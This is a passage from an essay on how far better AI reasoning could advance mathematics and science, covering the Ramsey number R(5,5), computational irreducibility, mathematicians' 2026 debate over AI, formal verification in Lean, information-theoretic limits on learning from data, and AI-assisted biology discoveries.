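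The lower bound comes from a party of 42 that avoids both patterns, which Geoffrey Exoo found in 1989. Proving that R(5,5) is 43 would require showing that no party of 43 avoids them. Forty-three guests form 903 pairs, and each pair has two possibilities, so there are 2⁹⁰³ cases, or about 7 × 10²⁷¹. Many of these are the same party with the names shuffled, but there are only about 6 × 10⁵² ways to shuffle 43 names, so at least 10²¹⁹ different parties remain. A computer testing a billion billion parties a second would need more than 10¹⁹³ years to test them all.

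Better methods avoid almost all of this work. In *R(5,5) ≤ 46*, Angeltveit and McKay (2024) ruled out all 2¹⁰³⁵ possible parties of 46. Their calculation took about 30 years of processor time, which a large cluster can supply in days or weeks. They then repeated it with independently written programs, which took about 50 more years of processor time.

The method starts with one guest, Ann, at a party of 46 where no five people all know each other and no five are all strangers. No four of the people Ann knows can all know each other, because Ann would make a fifth. A 1995 proof shows that a group with no four mutual acquaintances and no five mutual strangers has at most 24 members, so Ann knows at most 24 guests. By the same argument, with acquaintances and strangers swapped, there are also at most 24 guests she doesn't know. There are 45 other guests, so Ann knows between 21 and 24 of them.

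The next step is to list the possible circles of acquaintances. There are far too many of the smaller circles to list them all, so Angeltveit and McKay used a counting rule to restrict the list. The rule gives each guest a number based on how many pairs know each other inside the guest's circle and how many do outside it, and the 46 numbers must add up to zero. If every guest had a fairly ordinary circle, each number would be at least 1 and the total at least 46. So some guests must have an unusually close-knit circle, or an equally unusual set of strangers.

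| People in the circle | Possible circles | Close-knit circles used in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 352,366 | 4,428 |
| 23 | about 10¹¹ | 340,699 |
| 22 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ | 31,109 |
| 21 | about 5 × 10¹⁷ | 31 |

A longer version of the counting argument shows that some of these unusual guests must be linked to each other. The computer therefore took suitable pairs of close-knit circles, overlapped them at their shared guests, and tried to fill in the missing acquaintances. No attempt produced a valid party of 46.

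By April 2026 nobody had lowered the bound further. At a party of 43, each guest could know anywhere from 18 to 24 others, so the method would have to deal with more kinds of circle. A new idea might make this easy, or every proof might be enormous. P versus NP doesn't settle which, because it concerns how computing time grows as problems get larger, and R(5,5) is a single number.

Most experts expect the answer to be 43. *R(5,5) ≤ 48* (Angeltveit and McKay, 2017) attributes this to large computer searches that failed to find a valid party of 43. Researchers know 656 valid parties of 42, and Radziszowski reports strong evidence that there are no others. One valid party of 43 would refute the conjecture, and a computer could check it in a fraction of a second, but failed searches don't prove that none exists, no matter how many there are.

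AI has so far made more visible progress in finding examples. Cremer (2026), in *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers*, guided an OpenAI coding agent that raised the lower bound for R(6,8) from 134 to 135 and for R(8,10) from 343 to 345. The agent found its first improvement for R(8,10) less than two hours after Cremer asked. But the upper bounds remain at 423 and 4,402, so both numbers are still almost as uncertain as before. People can sometimes close such gaps completely. Angeltveit (2026), in *An exact value for the Ramsey number R(K₅, K₅−e)*, found an exact value of 30 for a close relative of R(5,5) in which one pair among the five strangers may know each other.

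### Processes without a shortcut

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram extends the argument from mathematics to science. His answer to the title's question is a firm no, because of what he calls computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no way to predict its behavior that takes much less work than following it step by step.

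Simple grids of black and white cells illustrate the idea. A fixed rule determines each row from the row above. Under Rule 90, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells diagonally above it is black. If the first row has one black cell, one can calculate the colour of any cell in row one million from the binary digits of its row number and position, without working out the rows in between. Rule 30 is similar, but its pattern looks random, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut.

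Mathematicians have proved part of what Wolfram claims. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed that computers can solve strictly more problems when they have substantially more time. For example, some problems with an input of length n can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n². Some very simple machines can also run any program encoded in their starting pattern. Wolfram mentions one with two states and three symbols, which Alex Smith proved universal in 2007. No general procedure can predict everything that such a machine will eventually do.

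The larger claim, Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, is a conjecture. It holds that almost any process that isn't obviously simple is as computationally sophisticated as any other, so an AI system could not in general predict the outcome of such a process faster than the process itself runs. Wolfram gives many examples but no proof, and no one has proved even that Rule 30 lacks a shortcut. Hartmanis and Stearns's proof uses problems constructed for the purpose, and a machine that can run any program may still behave predictably from most starting patterns.

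Wolfram also trained a neural network on 32 million examples of such a grid. The network predicted the simple regions well and usually got the complicated ones wrong. This is weak evidence about advanced AI, because the network had only about 800,000 parameters and a capable system could just run the rule.

Wolfram accepts that every irreducible process has "pockets of computational reducibility", features that we can predict with little computation, and that scientists mostly study these. He thinks people could not be content with such pockets forever, because we often have to deal with a problem in nature whether or not it has a shortcut. That seems right for some problems, but it is far from showing that most of the remaining questions in science are irreducible.

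### How far the limits reach problems people care about

Most of these results concern the worst case. They show that no method handles every question, but the questions people ask may not be hard. Many have turned out easier than their age suggested. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra took under an hour to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years. The conjecture concerns whether loops can cover a network so that each link lies on exactly two of them. Noga Alon called the proof surprisingly short (Howlett, 2026, *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*). Bloom thought someone could have found it in the 1980s (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*). He suspected that people had tried the obvious approach and given up when it failed, whereas the AI kept trying small variations.

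NP-complete problems are often manageable too. The standard example is deciding whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. Engineers routinely solve versions with millions of conditions when they check computer chips, and Angeltveit used a general-purpose program for solving such problems on the cases his own software couldn't finish.

But problems that aren't contrived can be hard too. Bloom expects that problems like the cycle double cover conjecture are a small proportion of those still open, and that nobody can tell in advance which they are. Much of modern encryption depends on problems that appear hard in typical cases, and people care whether it can be broken. Incompleteness has also affected a question that mathematicians cared about long before Gödel. The continuum hypothesis is that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set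 of real numbers. Hilbert put it first on his 1900 list of problems. Gödel and Paul Cohen later showed that nobody can prove or disprove it from the usual axioms, assuming these are consistent.

An infinite supply of theorems can also have little value. The statements 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4 and so on form an infinite list. There are also infinitely many Ramsey numbers, but few people have any use for the exact value of R(5,5), and even fewer for that of R(50,50). In 2023 mathematicians proved a better upper bound on R(k,k) for all large k, and they probably learned more from it than they would have from dozens of exact values.

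People can only take in statements of limited length, and there are finitely many of those, so infinity may not be the relevant measure. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts 1,000 symbols long. No civilisation could work through them all, but nearly all of them are meaningless or dull. The number that anyone would want settled might be in the thousands or too large to exhaust, and no theorem about proof or computation gives an estimate. Gödel's and Turing's results do not rule out a future in which machines have answered almost every question mathematicians now consider important, apart from those the accepted axioms leave open.

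## What mathematical work remains when proofs are cheap

Even if machines could quickly prove any theorem that has a reasonably short proof, someone would still have to decide what to prove and what to do with the result. Mathematicians also invent definitions, check that formal statements mean what they intended, and explain and apply each other's proofs. In 2026 they argued publicly about how much of this work machines would take over, and whether mathematics would suffer.

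### The argument among mathematicians

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published an open letter. They wrote that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, which takes time and human contact, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). They called AI companies' goals "severely misaligned" with those of mathematicians because the companies were racing to solve famous problems. By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). An earlier appeal, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, focused more on unreliable proofs, missing citations and unequal access to AI.

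Terence Tao signed the letter, although he had been optimistic about AI for years and had recently appeared in an OpenAI promotional video (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao said that further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone now harms the long-term health of mathematics. The Indian Express reports that he compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide explorers but are not their destination. He thinks failed attempts can teach more than the final solution, and that people may not explore other approaches if a machine reaches the solution too soon.

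Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, learned a lot from a problem he didn't solve. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he recalls trying at about 11 to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. He looked at the gaps between successive cubes (1, 7, 19, 37 and so on), then at the gaps between those gaps (6, 12, 18 and so on), and noticed that the second list increases by 6 each time. When he later studied such sequences at school, he understood them much better because he had already played with them.

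But Gowers did not sign, because he thinks mathematicians want different things. Some solve problems to gain understanding, while he and others seek understanding mainly so they can solve problems. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, most loves being the first to solve a hard problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026).

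Tsimerman, who has joined OpenAI's safety team, told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" be far better than professional mathematicians at what they currently do. Yu Deng, who won the medal in the same year and later signed the letter, expects people to keep supplying new theories while AI fills in the technical details. He said that as AI improves, mathematicians will redefine what counts as technical. Such redefinition has worked with earlier computers, but it can continue only as long as people remain better than AI at something.

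M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, doubts that they will. In a reply published by Proofs and Prompts, he asks why AI would become extremely good at proving theorems but stay weak at the rest of mathematics. He also points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by their output of papers, so it would be strange to blame machines for producing so much.

### Choosing questions and judging importance

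Machines can already generate questions, and OpenAI's model may have posed some of those it answered in October, but choosing good questions is harder. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) note that when every proof took painstaking effort, mathematicians naturally worked on problems that their community found interesting. They seldom had to say what made a problem interesting. If proofs become easy to produce, the effort required will no longer filter out uninteresting problems, and the literature could fill up with correct but unfruitful theorems.

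Tao told an audience at Harvard that people should now focus on asking new questions, explaining theorems and directing the machines, according to CafeF's *Terence Tao kêu gọi chuyển sang Toán học 2.0* (2026). But the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes in Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems, writing explanations or building theories will be disappointed.

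A theorem's importance depends partly on how useful it is to other mathematics, which a machine could estimate by using the theorem in other proofs. People also want to know some things for their own sake. A machine could learn to predict their tastes, perhaps better than a journal editor can, but if it predicted that people would love a theorem they then found dull, the prediction would be wrong.

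### Finding definitions and building theories

A good definition can make hard questions easy. Once Descartes had described points by pairs of numbers, people could find where a line meets a circle by solving an equation. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis argues that finding such ideas is often the hard part of mathematics. He describes a theorem of his own that was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework to express it in. A definition from that work also helped him prove a well-known conjecture.

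AI had apparently done nothing like this by August 2026. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) divides AI's main successes into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. None of them required an extensive new theory. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture, for example, used algebraic number theory, and a specialist in that field who had looked for a counterexample would probably have found one.

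That assessment predates the Navier–Stokes proof and the October release. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, has since told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes", though completing a research programme is different from conceiving one.

Tsimerman doubts that theory-building will remain out of AI's reach. He recalls people saying that a machine that could talk would never do mathematics, and later that one that could solve contest problems would never do research. Those predictions failed, but the one about theory-building could still be right. A better reason for doubt is that theory-building is a form of reasoning, so a machine that surpassed people at all reasoning would surpass them at theory-building too.

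Bessis's experience supports this objection. He discovered that his most original idea was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant branch of mathematics, and he thinks a good language model might have spotted the resemblance before he knew where his work was heading. He suspects that the literature contains a huge number of such unnoticed connections. Some new theories may therefore require less invention than they seem to.

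It could still be hard to train a machine to build theories, because recognising a good theory can take a long time. In *Terence Tao*, an interview from March 2026, Patel gives an example from astronomy. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits, but his model was at first less accurate than the ancient one with the Earth at the centre. It survived because of judgement that nobody can fully describe, let alone turn into a training signal. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel suggests that a conceptual breakthrough in mathematics can take a century to verify.

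People need much of that century, though, to learn a theory and try it out. Fast machines could get feedback much sooner by trying a new definition on thousands of problems and measuring how many proofs it shortens. They would not have to wait for better observations, the way astronomers did. Nobody knows how well this would work, and it might favour theories that help machines but that people find baffling.

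Even the sceptics mostly describe a temporary limit on what AI can do. Bessis thinks machines will probably surpass people in every aspect of mathematical creativity at some point, though he does not think current trends lead straight there. The essay on Schneier on Security expresses confidence that AI will eventually develop new concepts, and guesses that this will happen "sooner rather than later".

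### Checking that the theorem is the right one

If Lean has no bugs and nobody has added an extra axiom, a theorem that passes its check follows from the axioms. But the statement written in Lean may differ from the one people intended.

Klowden and Tao give Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is about natural numbers starting at 1, but Lean's natural numbers start at 0. An AI system that overlooked the difference could use 0³ + 1³ = 1³ to produce a formally certified proof that the theorem is false. The proof would be valid, but it would disprove a version of the theorem that allows 0, which Fermat did not claim.

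Errors can also make a theorem too easy to prove. Suppose a statement begins "if n is an even prime greater than 2". No such number exists, so any conclusion follows, including the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean would rightly accept the proof. Some conventions look odd to outsiders. Lean's main library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so "1/0 = 0" is a theorem there.

People can catch such mistakes without reading the proof. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had translated a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, producing 13 million lines, according to The Indian Express. A reader can see what the code proves by reading only the final statement and the definitions it uses. For this theorem, those definitions are little more than whole numbers, addition and powers. Other theorems depend on long chains of definitions. Kevin Buzzard has warned that a lot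 of mathematics is missing from Lean's libraries, so AI systems may have to write some definitions and could get them wrong. One bad definition in a shared library could affect every theorem that uses it.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects people to remain responsible for checking that statements and definitions capture what was intended, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). But machines could do most of the checking, for instance by testing a definition of "prime" on small numbers or warning the user that a statement has a surprising consequence. Only the user knows what they meant, so a machine may sometimes have to ask. Answering would probably take far less time than finding a difficult proof used to take, and a machine that chose its own problem wouldn't need to ask anyone.

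### Explaining proofs

A proof can be correct and still teach its readers very little. In a talk reported in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao described 100,000-line proofs that nobody understands, perhaps not even the people who prompted the AI to write them. Under a stricter test he has proposed, someone must be able to give a talk about the proof and answer questions. This requires knowing which steps were difficult, why the method works and where else it might apply. Tao calls working this out "proof digestion", and in July he published a digestion of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

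Formal proofs also need organising before other people can build on them. Early in 2026, the company Math Inc. used AI to formalise Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Volunteers had been working on the same formalisation for years. Bessis describes the result as an "orphaned" block of 200,000 lines with no clear definitions or theorems for others to reuse. Someone could still turn it into good library code, but there was little reward for doing so because the company had already taken the credit for being first.

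This supports the Fields medallists' fear that fast solutions can hinder other work. The unit distance disproof is evidence against this, since people soon reused its technique. The two cases may differ partly because the disproof was short enough to study.

Barak thinks people can keep up with AI because new abstractions compress old knowledge. Undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took generations to develop, and AI could similarly compress its own discoveries. We might not follow every step, just as we don't check how a computer multiplied two large numbers.

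Learning takes time even with perfect explanations. If a specialist needed a week to study each paper, the 722 manuscripts of the October release would take one person about 14 years. The world's mathematicians could easily share that reading, but machines could produce papers far faster than the number of mathematicians could grow. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said at the Stanford symposium that people may soon be able to outsource thinking but will still have to understand things for themselves.

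A machine could build on a formally verified theorem before anyone had read the proof. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, notes in the other reply published by Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians already routinely rely on theorems they have not fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb.

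### Applying the results

Some applications of mathematics require only more reasoning. In July, for example, Anthropic published two AI-derived results about breaking codes. Other uses are hard to foresee. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity. Barak points out that number theory has since contributed to public-key cryptography, and relativity to GPS. Machines could search for such uses much more systematically than people have.

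Applying a theorem to a physical system also requires measurements to check how well its equations describe that system. Engineers can rely on a theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations only as far as those equations describe their fluid.

### Limits on machines and human wishes

None of this is a good reason to think that a machine that reasoned better than people could never build theories, pose fruitful questions or explain proofs. Systems in 2026 were still weak at some of these tasks, but those weaknesses would not limit the more capable machines considered here. Such machines would still face the limits on proof and computation that apply to every reasoner, and they would need physical evidence for many applications.

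*Cei mai importanți matematicieni din lume* (Point.md) reports that the open letter's signatories also claimed that AI's ideas cannot be fully realised unless mathematicians develop them and connect them to existing knowledge. That may be true of systems that produce disorganised proofs. A machine that could build theories could presumably make those connections too, though students would still have to do their own learning.

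How much work is left for people depends largely on what they want from mathematics. If they want verified answers, they may only need to state their questions and occasionally confirm that a machine has understood them. If they want living mathematicians to understand every important result, mathematics can advance only as fast as people learn, and training a new specialist takes years. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Tao and others want that training to include more demanding oral exams. Barak would keep people involved partly because an educated public is better able to control its own future. He also mentions chess, which is thriving even though machines play it better than anyone.

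## What can be learned by thinking harder about existing data

Outside mathematics, reasoning has to start from observations. A biologist with unlimited time to think still can't learn how a cell works unless somebody has observed one. But scientists have already recorded an enormous amount of data that nobody has fully thought through, so a much better reasoner might make discoveries before running any new experiments. How many depends on how much information the existing records contain, which nobody has measured.

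### Kelly's objection and the reply to it

Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism." His example in The Technium is a scenario in which a new superhuman machine learns within hours to design artificial proteins, emails orders to laboratories, and has the parts for a tiny factory two days later. Kelly expects "not much" to happen the day after such a machine appears.

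His main example is ageing. He argues that no machine could discover how a cell ages by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, because researchers don't yet have enough of the right data. Likewise, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulating a cell wouldn't avoid the problem, in his view, because someone would have to check the simulation against real cells at the speed real cells live.

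Kelly is probably right about ageing, but he doesn't explain how to tell which questions existing data can answer. In reply, *If Anyone Builds It* lists six ways thinking can replace tests or speed them up. The table gives an example of each.

| What the reasoner does | What this could look like | Does it need a new test? |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the answer in earlier observations | Using old records of Mercury's orbit to test a theory of gravity | No |
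| Finds a faster test that is as reliable | Comparing clocks on satellites instead of waiting for an eclipse | Yes |
| Runs many quick, less reliable tests at once | Trying a drug on thousands of cell cultures | Yes |
| Combines several tests and untangles the results | Giving treatments in different combinations and separating their effects afterwards | Yes |
| Builds something that runs tests faster | Ordering one bacterium that can make every drug on a list | Yes |
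| Builds something that works under any of its best guesses | Giving a satellite two clocks, one for each theory of time | No |

Four of the six still require new tests, so they depend on how fast laboratories can work. The same is true of another of its examples, the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Better methods and equipment helped researchers map most of the genome in the last two years, but they still had to read the DNA in the laboratory.

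### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made a more extreme claim about what thought can achieve in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, and each change carries one bit. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when people have received 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. After years of analysis, their two leading theories are that the bits depict objects in five-dimensional space and that they encode a grid that changes by fixed rules.

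Ten years later a second message arrives, and its first 128 bits favour the five-dimensional theory. After the third message, people have to make a major change to the laws of motion they had guessed, and by the fifth they can predict almost exactly what will come next. Yudkowsky wrote the story to show how much a clever civilisation could infer from very little data, but even in the story, a few more bits settled a question that ten years of thought had not.

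He concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. A superintelligence with a webcam, he writes, would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. (General relativity is Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time.)

The physicist and blogger titotal replied in 2023 that three frames would not be enough to deduce even Newton's theory of gravity. Newton held that all masses attract each other, but two apples on a webcam fall side by side without visibly moving closer together. If they weigh 100 grams each and start half a metre apart, their attraction moves each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. titotal's figure is about a tenth of this, apparently because of a mistake in dividing by the apple's mass. A gentle breeze pushes on the apples several billion times harder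 than they pull on each other. When Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in 1798, he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

The fall has simpler explanations than an enormous unseen planet. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. titotal also tricked readers by asking them to deduce relativity from a picture of an apple and a picture of grass. Both were computer-generated, using software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

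Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote only that the machine would consider general relativity, while titotal mostly argues that the machine could not have good grounds to believe it. The spaceship also supports Yudkowsky a little, because Einstein began with the likeness between gravity and acceleration. But for a falling apple, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by something like one part in a billion, while one webcam pixel might cover a millimetre. Both theories predict the same pixels, so the frames can't change the odds between them. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, another reply to Yudkowsky, adds that a practically infinite number of possible universes would fit the three frames.

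### The limit on what analysis can extract

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to how much can be learned from existing data, which can be stated exactly using information theory. He writes that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

If an unknown has N equally likely values, finding the right one takes log₂ N bits of information, so it takes one bit to choose between two values and three bits to choose among eight. Call the unknown θ and the data D. The mutual information I(θ; D) is the average number of bits by which seeing D reduces uncertainty about θ. It is zero if D has nothing to do with θ. An analysis turns the data into some result f(D), such as a graph, a trained model or a theory. The data-processing inequality is

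I(θ; f(D)) ≤ I(θ; D).

In words, the result of an analysis never carries more information about the unknown than the data did.

The proof uses two ways to count the information about θ in D and f(D) together. First, f(D) adds nothing to D because it is computed entirely from D, so the total is I(θ; D). Second, the total is I(θ; f(D)) plus whatever D adds to f(D). That addition can't be negative, so I(θ; f(D)) is at most I(θ; D).

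D has to contain everything the reasoner knows, including textbooks and earlier experiments. Two data sets can be much more informative together than apart. For example, someone with a list of test results by patient number can tell who is ill only by combining it with a list of patients' names and numbers. The inequality still holds, because D is then both lists.

The inequality also allows for better reasoners to learn much more from existing data than people have, since people may extract only a small part of I(θ; D). For example, an encrypted message can contain all the information needed to determine the original text, even though nobody can recover it in practice. Better reasoners would still face the limits on computation.

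To learn more about θ than the I(θ; D) bits in the existing data, the reasoner needs new data. An experiment with k possible outcomes provides at most log₂ k bits, and reaches that maximum only if the outcomes are equally likely and free of random error.

### Twelve coins and a balance

An old puzzle shows what intelligence can and can't do about this limit. One of twelve coins is fake and is either heavier or lighter than the others. The task is to find the fake and determine whether it is heavy or light, using a balance scale as few times as possible.

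Any one of the twelve coins could be heavy or light, so there are 24 possibilities. Each weighing has three outcomes: the left pan sinks, the right pan sinks or they balance. Two weighings have only 3 × 3 = 9 combined outcomes, so they can't distinguish 24 possibilities, however cleverly someone chooses them. Three weighings have 27 outcomes. Finding the answer takes log₂ 24, or about 4.58, bits of information, and each weighing supplies at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58. Two weighings therefore supply at most 3.17 bits, and three supply at most 4.75.

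Counting outcomes doesn't prove that three weighings are enough, but the following method does. The first weighing compares coins 1 to 4 with coins 5 to 8, and each outcome leaves eight possibilities.

| First result | Second weighing | Second result | What remains | Third weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 9, 10, 11 against 1, 2, 3 | Balance | 12 is heavy or light | 12 against 1 |
| Balance | 9, 10, 11 against 1, 2, 3 | 9, 10, 11 sink | 9, 10 or 11 is heavy | 9 against 10 |
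| Balance | 9, 10, 11 against 1, 2, 3 | 9, 10, 11 rise | 9, 10 or 11 is light | 9 against 10 |
| 1–4 sink | 1, 2, 5 against 3, 6, 9 | 1, 2, 5 sink | 1 or 2 is heavy, or 6 is light | 1 against 2 |
| 1–4 sink | 1, 2, 5 against 3, 6, 9 | 1, 2, 5 rise | 3 is heavy, or 5 is light | 3 against 9 |
| 1–4 sink | 1, 2, 5 against 3, 6, 9 | Balance | 4 is heavy, or 7 or 8 is light | 7 against 8 |

If coins 5–8 sink in the first weighing, the same method works with "heavy" and "light" swapped.

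The first weighing has to be four against four. With five or more coins in each pan, a tilt leaves at least ten possibilities, and with three or fewer, a balance leaves at least twelve. Both are too many for the two remaining weighings to distinguish. An experimenter who compared the coins in pairs might need seven weighings, so good design can save four, but no amount of reasoning can save more.

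Sometimes even the best design falls short of the limit. Thirteen coins give 26 possibilities, and three weighings have 27 possible outcomes, but three weighings aren't enough. If the first weighing is four against four and balances, five coins and ten possibilities remain. Every other first weighing can also leave at least ten, and the two remaining weighings can distinguish only nine.

People don't always need the full answer, though. Someone who only wanted a coin that was certainly genuine would have one after the first weighing. Similarly, a device that works under several theories can make a test to decide between them unnecessary. Someone who stopped after two weighings and guessed which coin was fake and whether it was heavy or light would be right at most nine times in 24.

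### What Einstein had, and what the eclipse added

If Anyone Builds It gives Einstein's general relativity as its main example of a discovery that needed very little data. Einstein began work on the theory in 1907 with a puzzle that was already in the textbooks. An object's inertial mass determines how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Newton's theory doesn't explain why the two should be equal, but by 1889 Loránd Eötvös had found that they were, to about one part in 20 million. Einstein realised that if they are exactly equal, a person in a small closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration.

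He also had his own special relativity, under which no influence travels faster than light, whereas Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance. And he had Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun, the perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for all but about 43 arcseconds of this movement per century, roughly a hundredth of a degree. Urbain Le Verrier had noticed the discrepancy in 1859, using observations that went back to 1697. (His first estimate was 38 arcseconds, the figure titotal gives.)

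Einstein used these old data twice. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated that an early version of the theory gave Mercury only 18 extra arcseconds per century. The final version, in November 1915, gave 43, with no number he could have adjusted to fit the data.

General relativity also predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, while a simple calculation from Newton's theory gives about 0.87. During the eclipse of May 1919, British teams organised by Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington photographed stars near the Sun and reported bending of about 2.0 arcseconds from Brazil and 1.6 from the island of Príncipe.

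If Anyone Builds It argues that the eight-year wait for this test delayed nothing, because Mercury had already shown that the theory was right. It also considers the rule of counting only new observations a crutch for scientists who might otherwise fool themselves or cheat. That seems fair for a theory with no adjustable parameters. But the wait was eight years only if counted from 1911, when Einstein predicted about half the correct bending. The test came less than four years after he finished the theory. German astronomers went to Russia to measure the bending during an eclipse in August 1914, but the outbreak of war stopped them. If they had succeeded, their measurements would probably have contradicted Einstein's prediction at the time.

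The 1919 eclipse result did add information, because Mercury's orbit alone could not rule out every rival theory. For example, Paul Gerber published a formula in 1898 that gave the right figure for Mercury, but physicists later rejected the theory behind it. How much the eclipse added depends on how sure people already were. Someone who was 90% sure which of two results it would give could expect to gain less than half a bit of information.

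General relativity is good evidence that existing data can be enough to find a new theory. Einstein spent eight years on it, mostly working on concepts and mathematics, and a better reasoner might have needed far less time. But he relied on two centuries of astronomy and on instruments built to compare masses very precisely, and webcam footage could not have replaced either. Relativity is also an example chosen because it succeeded. Physicists now have several candidate theories that combine gravity with quantum mechanics, and no existing measurement has settled which, if any, is right.

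### From physics to biology

The theory Einstein had to find was unusually compact. The equations of general relativity fit on one line and apply to every planet, clock and ray of light, so a few precise measurements can rule out many alternatives. Mercury's orbit is also a clean test, because astronomers can calculate nearly everything else that affects it.

Biology depends much more on details that could have been different. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, so writing it down without compression takes about six billion bits. Nobody could have deduced that sequence from the laws of physics, since evolution could have produced a different one. A cell also contains thousands of kinds of protein, and knowing what one does may reveal little about another.

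But biology has regularities too, and machines can learn them. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from their sequences, including shapes nobody has measured. This counts against the strongest form of Kelly's view. AlphaFold also required specialised data that scientists had collected over decades, as Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* notes.

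Understanding ageing probably requires more new data than relativity did, but less than sequencing the genome did. An AI that had read all the published research might notice that results from separate fields point to the same mechanism. It couldn't fill in measurements that nobody had made, and many existing records show which changes accompany ageing without showing which of them cause it.

### What AI has found in old databases

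In 2026 Anthropic's new biology laboratory tested how much Claude could find in public genetic data. In the first project it announced, about 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that the agents started with more than 200,000 enzymes, and Scripps News reports that they picked out 3,500 and then the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for one of these enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic said this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

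The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a common gene-editing tool, but Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes the new system's function as "still unknown". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said he had found the same enzymes in 2022 and uploaded unpublished drafts about them to Claude. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*.

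This dispute matters a great deal for deciding how much credit Claude deserves, but less for deciding whether old data hold undiscovered information. Mestre says his group analysed the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its agents found for themselves. If so, the clues were available to anyone who looked, although few people had.

A second project, announced in November, included a clearer laboratory check. It concerned vaults, hollow protein shells that biologists discovered in rat cells in 1986. A human cell may contain about 10,000 of them, and nobody knows what they do. Researchers had already found bacterial genes that resemble the gene for the main vault protein, and some had suggested that the bacterial proteins also form shells. In *Prokaryotic homologs of the major vault protein form engineerable vault nanocapsules*, Athukoralage, Yoon and colleagues searched about 15 billion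 proteins and found relatives of the vault protein in 29 major groups of bacteria and four of archaea, another kind of single-celled organism.

The search could not show that these proteins assemble into vaults. Claude helped choose 44 of the genes, and the researchers put them into *E. coli*. Fifteen produced protein that the team could purify, and seven of those formed vault-like particles, according to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026). The preprint's abstract gives eight instead of seven. Either way, the experiment confirmed fewer than a fifth of the 44 candidates. Some of the others may form vaults in their own species, since a protein can fail in *E. coli* for reasons unrelated to its ability to form vaults.

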